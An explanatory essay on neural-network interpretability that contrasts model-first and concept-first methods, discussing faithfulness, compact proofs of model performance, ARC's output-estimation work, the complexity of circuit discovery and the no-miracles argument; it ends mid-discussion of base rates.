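# Can Neural Network Behaviour Be Explained in Advance? Model-First and Concept-First Interpretability

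## What would it mean to explain a neural network before looking inside it?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. The network turns an input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of weights, adds more weights, and applies a simple fixed function to the result, such as replacing every negative number with zero. In symbols, a layer turns $x$ into $\sigma(Wx + b)$, where $W$ is the table of weights, $b$ is the list of added weights, and $\sigma$ is the fixed function. The numbers the layers produce for a given input are called activations. The last layer's numbers give the output, such as the name of the animal in a photograph or a probability for each word that might come next in a sentence.

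Developers choose the layout of the layers (the architecture), the data and the measure of error, but not the weights. The weights start at random values, and an automatic procedure compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over a great many examples, adjusting every weight slightly each time to reduce the error. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Nobody writes the procedure that the finished network follows, and developers almost never know what it is, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

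Interpretability researchers try to work out what neural networks have learned and how they compute their outputs, but they disagree about where an explanation should come from. Some look inside the trained network and try to describe what they find. Others start with something people already understand, such as a known algorithm or a familiar concept, and check whether the network fits it. If a textbook on the task can supply a good explanation, researchers can save a lot of work by writing it down first and using the network only to check it. Otherwise, they have to work up from millions of activations without knowing what they are looking for.

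### What there is to find inside

Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Its layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, which transforms each token's numbers separately. Every component adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, so the activations at any layer are the original input plus everything earlier components have added.

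A single neuron, which is one number in one of these lists, often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers talk about features instead. Features are variables that the network computes with, and they are often directions in its activations, meaning weighted combinations of many neurons. Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict the presence of some concept, and they also require that changing the feature changes the behaviour connected with that concept. They allow for concepts that have no natural description in human terms.

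A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a given behaviour. In a graph of the network, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges, a circuit is a piece of the graph. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) require only that it contain at least one path from inputs to outputs. A much-studied circuit in a small language model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary".

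A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen concept from a network's activations. They label some inputs (for example, by whether each sentence is in the past tense), record the activations for each, and fit the classifier to the labels. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept, but this doesn't show whether the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat this gap as one of the field's recurring problems.

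In an intervention, the researcher goes further by changing an activation by hand and observing the effect on the output. In a simple example from Sharkey and colleagues, the researcher runs a language model on "the capital of Italy is" and saves the activations at one place in the network. The researcher then runs it on "the capital of France is" and pastes the saved activations in at the same place. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that place affects how the model distinguishes the two prompts. The swap doesn't show how the model handles what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Even a clear effect shows only that a component matters. Working out what it does takes more experiments, partly because later components can compensate for damage to earlier ones, as Hu and colleagues note.

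A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network trained to approximate activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned list. This can be written $h \approx Dz$, where $h$ is the vector of activations, the columns of $D$ are the directions, and almost all the entries of $z$ are zero. Training uses no concept labels. Afterwards, researchers look at the inputs that activate each direction and propose a name for it. The method still makes assumptions about what form features take.

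### Two senses of "faithful"

Interpretability researchers want explanations that are faithful to the network, but "faithful" has two meanings, and much of the argument depends on which is meant. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the network's.

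Their definition of explanatory faithfulness compares a network $M$ with an explanation $E$, which is an algorithm, layer by layer over a range of inputs $D$. For each input in $D$ and each layer $i$, the explanation gives values $s_i$ and the network computes activations $x_i$. The explanation is explanatorily faithful on $D$ to the extent that $s_i$ is close to $x_i$ at every layer. Behavioural faithfulness requires this match only at the final output.

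Suppose two ordinary programs each add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One uses a loop that adds 1, then 2, then 3, so its running total goes 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on up to 5050. The other uses the formula $n(n+1)/2$. It computes $100 + 1 = 101$, then $100 \times 101 = 10{,}100$, then halves that to get 5050. Each program is a behaviourally faithful account of the other, because they give the same answer here and would do so if 100 were replaced by any other positive whole number. But they compute different intermediate values along the way, so the formula is wrong as an explanation of how the loop works.

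A loop that adds the numbers from 1 to 100 and the formula $n(n+1)/2$ both return 5050, but intervening on them shows that they compute it differently. Halfway through, the loop's total is 1275, and if we add 1 to it, the program returns 5051. The formula has no halfway total to change, and adding 1 to its first intermediate value, $n+1 = 101$, gives $100 \times 102 / 2 = 5100$. The two programs can also return different results on unusual inputs. Given $n = -4$, a typical loop from 1 to $n$ never runs and returns 0, while the formula returns 6. Someone who explained the loop by the formula and checked only positive numbers would therefore predict the wrong answer for $-4$.

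The two programs compute the same thing by different algorithms. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished what a machine computes from which algorithm it uses and from how the hardware carries that algorithm out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place explanatory faithfulness at the level of the algorithm.

Neural networks can differ in the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check it, and two use counting to detect duplicates. From each procedure they generated 100 transformers with differing weights and architectures. All 600 scored at least 96% on the task, so accuracy would reveal almost nothing about whether a given network sorted or counted. Sun and Toneva then compared the networks' internal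 activations, using a measure that is high when two procedures can't be told apart by their activations. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures.

The definition doesn't specify how to match a human explanation to a real network. The explanation usually has variables like "the running total" or "the list is sorted", whereas $x_i$ is a long vector of numbers, so somebody has to decide which activations stand for which variable. Méloux and colleagues describe such a mapping, which should give the same result whether we run the network one step and then translate into the algorithm's terms, or translate first and then run the algorithm one step. Causal abstraction is the claim that an algorithm's variables correspond to parts of the network in this way and also respond to interventions as those parts do. It is probably the closest thing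 the field has to a working test of whether an explanation is faithful to the network.

Many published scores test something weaker. Researchers usually call a circuit faithful if it reproduces the full network's outputs on some task when they hold everything outside the circuit at replacement values. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) points out that a circuit can score well because it happens to work with those particular values. It can then score higher than a circuit of equal size that does better on a held-out behavioural test.

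### What counts as knowing in advance

Before studying a network's activations, researchers might already know about four things: its weights and architecture, the task and its subject matter, the theory of how training shapes networks, and existing human concepts. Researchers use the phrase "a priori" for more than one of these, which causes confusion.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that researchers "a priori know" a network's weights. In a sense that's right, since the developers have the exact values in a file. Anyone with that file can run the network on an input and write down every multiplication. The result is formally a proof that this input gives this output, though they say it is neither concise nor illuminating. But the weights are the product of training, so anyone who deduces an explanation from them has already looked inside the trained model. Deduction from the weights is therefore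 a separate case with its own difficulties. The architecture alone is different, because people fix it before training starts. It limits what a network could compute but doesn't determine what it does compute, and it belongs most naturally with the theory of training.

A person who knows the task can list the loop and the formula as two ways of summing numbers without having seen either program. Knowledge of the task includes knowledge of the data. If every bracket in a body of text eventually closes, one might expect a network trained on it to keep track of open brackets. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call knowledge of the subject "domain theory" and knowledge of neural networks, whatever their use, "model theory". They think interpreting a network for proteins should require only minimal knowledge of proteins, and hope that biologists will instead learn about proteins from the network. Even if researchers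 need little domain theory, it could still help them.

A theory of training would predict what kinds of structure a given architecture, dataset and training method tend to produce. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls such a theory "learning mechanics" and contrasts it with most existing interpretability work, which has described the mechanisms in trained networks more than it has explained why they form.

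Human concepts, the last of the four, are categories such as "past tense" or "deception". The advantage of explaining a network in these terms is that people already understand them, but the network may not use the same categories.

An explanation is a priori if somebody specifies it from the task, the data, the training process or human concepts before examining the trained network's internals. Philosophers normally use the term more strictly, for knowledge that doesn't rest on experience at all. Here the knowledge can rest on experience, as knowledge about proteins does, as long as it comes before the examination of the particular network being explained.

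Researchers can specify an explanation in advance without accepting it in advance. Hu and colleagues warn researchers to treat their unit of explanation, whether neuron, feature or circuit, as an empirical hypothesis and not "an *a priori* assumption". Their concern is with people who settle on a unit and never test the choice, so it doesn't apply to someone who writes down an algorithm beforehand and then tests it. If the standard is explanatory faithfulness, the test has to happen inside the network, because that's the only place to get the $x_i$. Both sides therefore have to look inside, but they disagree about whether a faithful explanation can be written down before anyone does.

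### Two ways of working, and their many names

Model-first researchers start from a trained network's internals and try to work out what they compute. Concept-first researchers start from a concept or algorithm that people have chosen and look for it in the network. Suppose both want to explain a network that sums the numbers from 1 to $n$. A model-first researcher might record activations for many values of $n$, notice a quantity that always equals $n + 1$, and infer that the network uses the formula $n(n+1)/2$. A concept-first researcher would first write down both the formula and a loop that adds the numbers one at a time, then check which one's intermediate values appear in the activations.

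This division goes by several names. Sharkey and colleagues call the model-first approach "reverse engineering", in which researchers break the network into components, propose a role for each, and test the proposals. They call the concept-first approach "concept-based interpretability", in which researchers propose the roles first and then search for components that fill them. Méloux and colleagues draw a similar distinction between "where-then-what", which means finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and "what-then-where", which means picking a candidate algorithm and then looking for where the network carries it out. The two pairs of terms don't match exactly, because a concept-based study may use a probe to look for a single concept, while what-then-where begins with a whole algorithm. Researchers also mix the approaches in practice. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the usual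 search for a circuit begins with a task that people have defined, which they count as a concept-based step.

"Bottom-up" and "top-down" are the most common labels but the least reliable, because their meaning varies between papers. Sun and Toneva use them much as Méloux and colleagues use their pair, with "bottom-up" for finding a circuit before interpreting it and "top-down" for proposing algorithms before aligning them with the network. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026), "bottom-up" refers to mechanistic interpretability in general and "top-down" to representation engineering, a family of methods that deals with patterns across populations of neurons. This second distinction is mostly between small parts and large patterns, and a researcher could approach either with or without a concept already in mind.

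The word "mechanistic" is also ambiguous. Chris Olah, who led early work on circuits in image networks, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish that work from methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) have since identified four uses in *Mechanistic?*. The narrow technical sense covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, and the broad technical sense covers any research that describes a network's internals. Of the two cultural senses, one covers work from the community that grew up around the term and the other covers all interpretability research.

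Whether concept-first work counts as mechanistic depends on which sense of the word an author has in mind. Sharkey and colleagues include both approaches. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude concept-based work because, they argue, its explanations aren't causal. Barez and colleagues don't count a probe alone, but they do count it once researchers use the direction it finds to intervene on the network. Usage seems to be drifting towards the broader sense, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic, although probes are older than mechanistic interpretability. A study described as mechanistic may therefore have started from either the model or a concept.

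## If every weight is known, why does the explanation not follow?

Researchers can measure a neural network much more precisely than biologists can measure a cell. They know the exact value of every weight, can repeat an experiment and get the same numbers, and can set any activation to any value. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a physicist knowing all the fundamental particles and forces and being able to move single atoms at will. Yet researchers usually can't explain how a network does what it does. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a limit of naive reductionism, since complete knowledge of the parts hasn't led to an understanding of the whole.

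### Marr's three levels

In 1982 Marr distinguished between what a machine computes (the computational level), which algorithm it uses (the algorithmic level) and how the hardware runs it (the implementation level). The loop and the formula for adding up the numbers from 1 to $n$ are the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level.

In a neural network, the implementation level consists of multiplications by the weights and the hardware that performs them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think we know essentially everything about this level. If the network has one narrow task, such as adding two numbers, we also know the computational level fairly well. We don't know the algorithm in between, and the puzzle is why we can't work it out from the implementation level.

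One reason is that weights don't come with labels. Training doesn't divide a network into named steps the way a programmer divides source code, and the network's layers needn't correspond to steps of an algorithm. Gauderis and colleagues note that a computation spread over several layers can sometimes be flattened into fewer, and that some circuits stretch across layers. Networks with different weights can also implement the same algorithm, as Sun and Toneva's did. Finding the algorithm therefore requires working out which facts about the weights matter.

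### The explanation that is always available

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the trace of a network's arithmetic on one input the "straightforward explanation". It proves what the output is for that input, but it is as long as the computation itself and gives no information about any other input. They want explanations that compress, just as an equation and a starting position can replace a table of a pendulum's positions, however long. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

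For a small enough task, we can collect the traces for every input. A network that adds two numbers modulo 113 (dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder) has $113 \times 113 = 12{,}769$ possible inputs, and a computer can run them all in moments. This gives us the network's exact accuracy and a table of its answers, but not the algorithm it uses. Researchers had to find that by other means.

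No one could compile even a full table of a language model's inputs and outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{47}$, different prompts of ten tokens. At a billion prompts per second, running them all would take more than $10^{20}$ times the age of the universe. Any general claim about such a model covers many inputs, so it has to rest on some regularity in how the model computes.

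### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much a known regularity shortens a proof of a model's performance. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are $64^4$, or about 17 million, possible inputs, which is few enough to check them all. The transformers got 99.92% of them right on average.

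The researchers first worked out how one of the transformers did this, then confirmed that the others worked the same way. The attention head gives each integer about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower integer, so 12 gets nearly 12 times as much weight as 10. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

They then used this account to prove that a transformer's accuracy was at least some value $b$. Each proof consists of a program that calculates $b$ from the weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the program never returns a value above the true accuracy. Nearly all of a proof's length comes from running the program, so the researchers measured length by counting arithmetic operations.

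The researchers wrote 102 strategies for such proofs. The brute-force strategy runs the transformer on every input. The "cubic" strategy relies on the transformer's output being a sum of a few separate paths. The researchers used this to prove that if a transformer is right on certain simple sequences, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more complicated sequences built from the same numbers. That leaves on the order of $64^3$ cases to check. The "sub-cubic" strategies reduce the computation further by using the rest of the account, for example that the weight on a number hardly depends on which number comes last in the sequence.

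| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | about $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | about $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | about $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | about $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | about $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | about $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | about $2^{13}$ |

The last column counts how many numbers we would still need to look up to determine the transformer's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each of $2^{24}$ inputs, or $2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof needs about 16,000. It also takes about four million times fewer operations, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. In this sense, Gross and colleagues can measure their understanding of the transformer by how much it reduced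 what they had to check.

The refinement in the bottom two rows shows how a little understanding of the network can improve a proof. Suppose two parts of a network contribute to the score of the right answer, depending on some number $y$. When $y$ is 1 they contribute 0 and 10, and when $y$ is 2 they contribute 10 and 0, so the total is always 10. A proof that saves time by taking the worst case of each part separately gets $0 + 0 = 0$, because it uses $y = 1$ for one part and $y = 2$ for the other. If we know that the second part depends mostly on $y$, we can add its average for each $y$ to the first part before taking the worst case, which gives 10. In the real transformers, this method doubled the guaranteed accuracy with roughly the same amount of computation.

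Gross and colleagues also found that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. Some of their proofs treat the table of attention scores as having a single pattern, "larger numbers get more weight". This simplification was more accurate for some transformers than for others, and where it was more accurate, the same kind of proof tended to give a higher guarantee. The correlation was moderate ($R^2$ was 0.41 for the strategy with the clearest trend), so a high guarantee is only rough evidence that the explanation is right.

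People found the explanation by studying the weight matrices, not by deducing it from them, and the proof then measured how much of the behaviour it accounted for. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, presents compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations found by other methods. The proof works equally well wherever the explanation came from. Someone who knew the task and what attention heads do could plausibly have guessed "attend to the largest number and copy it" without examining any transformer, but they would probably not have guessed that the copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, which affects roughly 0.01% of inputs.

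### Small errors that add up

The sub-cubic proofs guarantee only 70% accuracy for transformers that are more than 99.9% accurate. Much of the gap comes from what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The strongest pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times stronger than the next, so ignoring everything else does very little harm. But the table of scores is a product of several weight matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately, they had to allow for the small parts left out combining in the most damaging way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

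In practice the leftovers behave like noise and mostly cancel out. Proving this without multiplying everything out would require knowing why they cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short reason. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that are right in typical cases.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped to fund their project, has since pursued this idea. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would. Averaging the outputs for $N$ random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by $N$. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as the network itself, that an algorithm could use to match this accuracy in the time it takes to run the network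 $N$ times.

The estimate has to be deductive, or what ARC calls "mechanistic", although ARC has no formal definition of the word. Suppose a network takes strings of $n$ bits, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. We then try a hundred strings and get 1 each time. By sampling, we would estimate an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only those hundred strings and return $100/2^n$, which is almost 0 for large $n$, because the explanation so far gives no reason for the other strings to behave the same way. Any such reason has to be part of the explanation.

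ARC is mainly interested in rare disasters, for which sampling works badly. If a failure needs three independent conditions to hold and each has a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is $10^{-18}$. Estimating this probability by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with a few million runs in total, and multiply the results.

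### Estimating a random network's output

ARC researchers have achieved their goal for one kind of network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied networks made only of MLP layers, with random weights and inputs drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve). Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate distribution for the activations at each layer in turn, without running any inputs through the network.

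Take a neuron whose value $z$ before the fixed function follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the function replaces negative numbers with zero, the average result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(z, 0)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma,$$

so there is no need to sample values of $z$. The difficulty is that the results no longer follow a normal distribution, and the next layer receives a mixture of them. In a wide network with random weights, each neuron in the next layer adds up many such values, so the sum is again close to normal. Wu and colleagues keep track of the remaining departures from the normal distribution with quantities called cumulants. The first two orders of cumulants give the means and covariances, and higher orders capture subtler relationships between neurons. Tracking more of them costs more time and, in a wide enough network,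 reduces the error.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, sampling needs more operations than their method, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while most of their experiments used one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The method did especially well on rare events, estimating probabilities of around two in a million to within 30% with about as much computation as 5,695 samples.

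This is real deduction from weights, and it shows that compounding errors don't always make such deduction fail. But a random network has learned nothing, so it contains no algorithm to find. The method also relies on the weights being unrelated to each other, which training changes. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for untrained networks. They suggest splitting a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this to future work.

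Even success might not give people an explanation they could use. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects the explanations of real networks to be as large as the networks and perhaps as incomprehensible, with an algorithm reading them instead of a person. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) accepts that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this approach.

### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

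*AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, and it shows roughly where deduction from weights stops working. The networks ARC has studied longest take in a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. With a list of two numbers, this means finding the smaller one.

The smallest of these has two neurons and ten weights, and its explanation does follow from the weights. ARC built a tidied version by hand that is always right. Its two neurons, $a$ and $b$, start at 0. When the network reads a number $x$, the new value of $a$ is $\max(0,\, x - a + b)$ and the new value of $b$ is $\max(0,\, a - b - x)$. At the end, the first position scores $a - b$ and the second scores $b - a$. If the list is 3, 5, reading the 3 sets $a$ to 3 and leaves $b$ at 0. Reading the 5 sets $a$ to $5 - 3 = 2$ and again leaves $b$ at 0. The first position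 scores 2 and the second scores −2, so the network correctly picks the 3. For any two numbers, the final $a - b$ equals the second number minus the first. The trained network does nearly the same thing, but for some inputs it weighs the two numbers very slightly differently. From the size of the mismatch, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

That analysis covered the network's behaviour one region at a time, where a region is a set of inputs on which the output is a simple weighted sum. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for lists of three numbers, where the network has 32 weights, and believes it more or less understands that network. It doesn't believe it understands the network for lists of ten, which has 16 neurons and 432 weights.

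ARC worked out what five of the larger network's 16 neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number so far, with a short delay, and others compute the largest number with one entry left out. This suggested an algorithm for the whole task, which ARC used to build a network by hand. The hand-built network is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one, but it has 22 neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to them. The algorithm therefore didn't explain how the trained network gets its answers, even though studying that network had suggested it.

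In January 2026, ARC wrote that estimating this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by sampling would be a major breakthrough. In the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described this target as surprisingly difficult for networks of dozens to hundreds of weights.

### Is the search itself too hard?

There are mathematical limits on how much a better search algorithm could help researchers find circuits. A network with 100 components has $2^{100}$ possible subsets, or about $10^{30}$, which is too many to try one by one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many natural versions of the search problem are intractable for MLPs, including finding the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's output on a given input. That problem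 is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Many of these circuit-finding problems remain intractable even if an approximate answer is acceptable.

Some more modest searches are easy, such as finding a working circuit with at least one component it needs. If we remove the components one by one, in any order, some single removal must break the network, because the full network works and the empty one doesn't. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a removal in about ten tests for a network of 1,000 components. But the circuit left just before that removal may still contain many components that do nothing useful.

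Sun and Toneva, citing Adolfi and colleagues, call mechanistic interpretability computationally prohibitive on larger models. That seems too strong a conclusion about trained networks. NP-hardness means that no fast method works on every network, including those designed to be difficult. Planning delivery routes is also NP-hard, yet companies find good routes every day. Training might produce networks whose circuits are much easier to find than the worst case, as it did with the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. But nobody has proved that it usually does, and the 432-weight network is a reason not to assume so.

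Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) points out that this would apply to neural networks too. In that worst case, knowing every weight would not help anyone explain the network. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would scramble a network, but ARC wants methods that would work even on one with something hidden in it. It therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. If that turns out to be necessary, an explanation would have to draw on the network's training as well as its final weights.

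A complete record of a network's training can fail to explain how the network works. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed is in principle enough to reproduce every one of its weights. Someone with that program would have to repeat the training to get the weights, and would still need to explain them.

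ARC describes its result on random networks as part of the "base case" of an argument that it hopes to extend through training. By the end of 2025 it had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final set of weights is trained. For a large language model, we can currently compute the output for any prompt we run, but we cannot deduce from the weights a general account of how the model produces it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the resulting situation a peculiar reversal, because physicists look for mathematics to describe what they observe, while interpretability researchers already have the mathematics and have to experiment on it to find out what it does.

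## Why do mechanistic researchers say the model must come first?

If nobody can deduce an explanation from the weights, researchers need another source of ideas about what a network computes. Human concepts and textbook algorithms are the cheapest source, since people already have them. Many mechanistic researchers distrust them anyway, for reasons that fit into a short argument:

1. Training sets a network's weights, and nobody designs the procedure that results.
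2. The variables in that procedure therefore need not match concepts that people already have.
3. An explanation is explanatorily faithful only if its variables match the network's.
4. So nobody can assume, before examining a network, that an explanation written in familiar terms is faithful to it.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and the third follows from the definition of explanatory faithfulness. People disagree about how often the mismatch in the second premise occurs and how much the conclusion rules out.

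### How different are a network's concepts from ours?

Sharkey and colleagues warn against assuming that a language model works as a person does, even when its text reads as if a person wrote it. They point first to differences in ability. A model 1% of the size of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, predicts the next token better than people do. Other networks predict a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, which people can't do, so those networks had no human method to learn.

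Networks can also match people's accuracy while relying on different cues. Some image networks recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and some recognise fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Someone describing in advance how to recognise a fish would probably list fins and scales but not fingers, so knowing about fish isn't enough to predict which cues a network will use. But the example doesn't show that the network uses anything people have no word for, because "finger" is an ordinary concept, and anyone who had looked through the training photographs might have guessed that it would matter.

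Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make that further claim in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. One of their examples is move 37 by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players. Presumably some general pattern on the board prompted it, and Hewitt and colleagues write that people have yet to understand that pattern.

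Familiar words can also mislead. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather call its concept $\text{sentiment}_M$, with $M$ for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. They think researchers are biased towards finding human-like things in networks, and that human labels make this bias worse.

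Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so their paper illustrates the second premise more than it establishes it. They also concede that a long enough description in ordinary words might capture any machine concept. If so, someone without a word for a concept could still write the right explanation in advance, but would be less likely to think of it.

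### The Explanatory View

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a more philosophical reason for starting with the model. On what they call the Explanatory View, a network's internal computations are an implicit explanation of its answers, and the researcher's job is to extract it. If we instead treat the network as an oracle that gives answers without reasons, and it recommends buying a certain stock, we have only external grounds for believing it, such as its record so far. They call the ideal version of the implicit explanation the "ur-explanation", and explanatory faithfulness means matching it.

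This leads them to a definition of mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions:

- **Model-level.** The explanation is about the network itself, not about the prompts, tools and other software around it.
- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" fails, because there is no aether.
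- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows the causes step by step without gaps. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" only cites a law. A mechanistic explanation would add that the atoms vibrate more and move further apart.
- **Falsifiable.** Some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

None of these four conditions concerns where an explanation came from, so a textbook algorithm that met them all would qualify even if it was written down before training began.

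Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour the model more strongly, arguing that interpreting a protein network takes model theory (knowledge of networks) but very little domain theory (knowledge of proteins). They reason that a network's activations depend on its weights and inputs, so understanding how the activations are organised is a problem about networks. An explanation limited to existing biology would also leave out anything the network has learned about proteins that biologists don't know.

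This seems right about finding structure but less convincing about interpreting it. For example, researchers at Meta trained a network called ESM-2 to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. Suppose somebody finds a direction in its activations that responds to certain stretches of sequence. Model theory might be enough to show that the direction is real and affects the output. But recognising what those stretches have in common, such as binding to the same metal, requires some knowledge of biology or a database that biologists have built. Facts about proteins also affect the activations themselves, because the activations depend on the inputs.

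### Would a network's success otherwise be a miracle?

The Explanatory View assumes that networks contain explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this assumption with the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which Hilary Putnam made famous in the 1970s. The argument starts from the fact that our best scientific theories make accurate new predictions. For example, satellite navigation works because engineers rely on relativity. If relativity were nowhere near the truth, its success would be an enormous coincidence, so relativity is probably at least roughly true, and the things it describes are probably real.

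Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning twice, first with the network in place of the theory. The network makes accurate predictions about inputs that were not in its training data, which would be miraculous if nothing inside it corresponded to the structure of the world. So it probably contains representations of real things and computations that follow real regularities.

In the second step, the researcher's explanation takes the place of the theory and the network takes the place of the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that if the explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations are representations, then it is probably close to the ur-explanation, because it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to be wrong. To represent a property, an activation must carry information about the property, and the network must use that information. A researcher must also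 be able to paste in activations from elsewhere and make the network respond to an input as if it had the property when it does not.

In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) cast doubt on the first step. Philosophers say that a theory accommodates evidence, rather than predicting it, if someone built the theory to fit that evidence. A network's success on inputs much like its training data is closer to accommodation. Training selected the network for fitting those patterns, so its success is not a miracle that needs explaining.

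Pizzochero and Ratti trained a small image network to detect cancer in tissue samples from one Dutch hospital, then tested it on 34,904 image patches from another that stained its slides differently. The chance that the network would rank a random cancerous patch above a random healthy one was 98% at the first hospital and 94% at the second. But the new patches it got right were mostly close to its training data. On a scale where 0 means a patch coincides with the training data and 1 means it is unrelated, the median distance was 0.11 for patches the network got right and 0.19 for those it got wrong. The researchers found something similar with ESM-2. For 300 proteins added to a database about five years after the model's training data ended, the median distance for correct answers was between 0.16 and 0.22, depending on how many neighbouring sequences they compared.

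This weakens the first step without removing it. Selection explains why we have a network that works, but something inside the network must still make it work. Pizzochero and Ratti themselves treat success at the second hospital as evidence that the network relies on features of the cancer and not just on one hospital's stains. The kind of mechanism remains open, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that a network may have memorised answers or may use a collection of faulty rules of thumb. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel first developed a no-miracles argument for AI, then retreated in *Explaining AI's successes* (2026) to a more cautious argument that supports only "quasi-representations", which would be representations if they were also *about* something.

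The second step is weaker still. The fact that an explanation passes a test tells us little unless wrong explanations usually fail it, and we also need to know how common right explanations are to begin with. Suppose right explanations pass 90% of the time, wrong ones pass 10% of the time, and one in a hundred of the explanations that researchers propose is right. Then the probability that an explanation which passes is right is

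$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 0.08.$$

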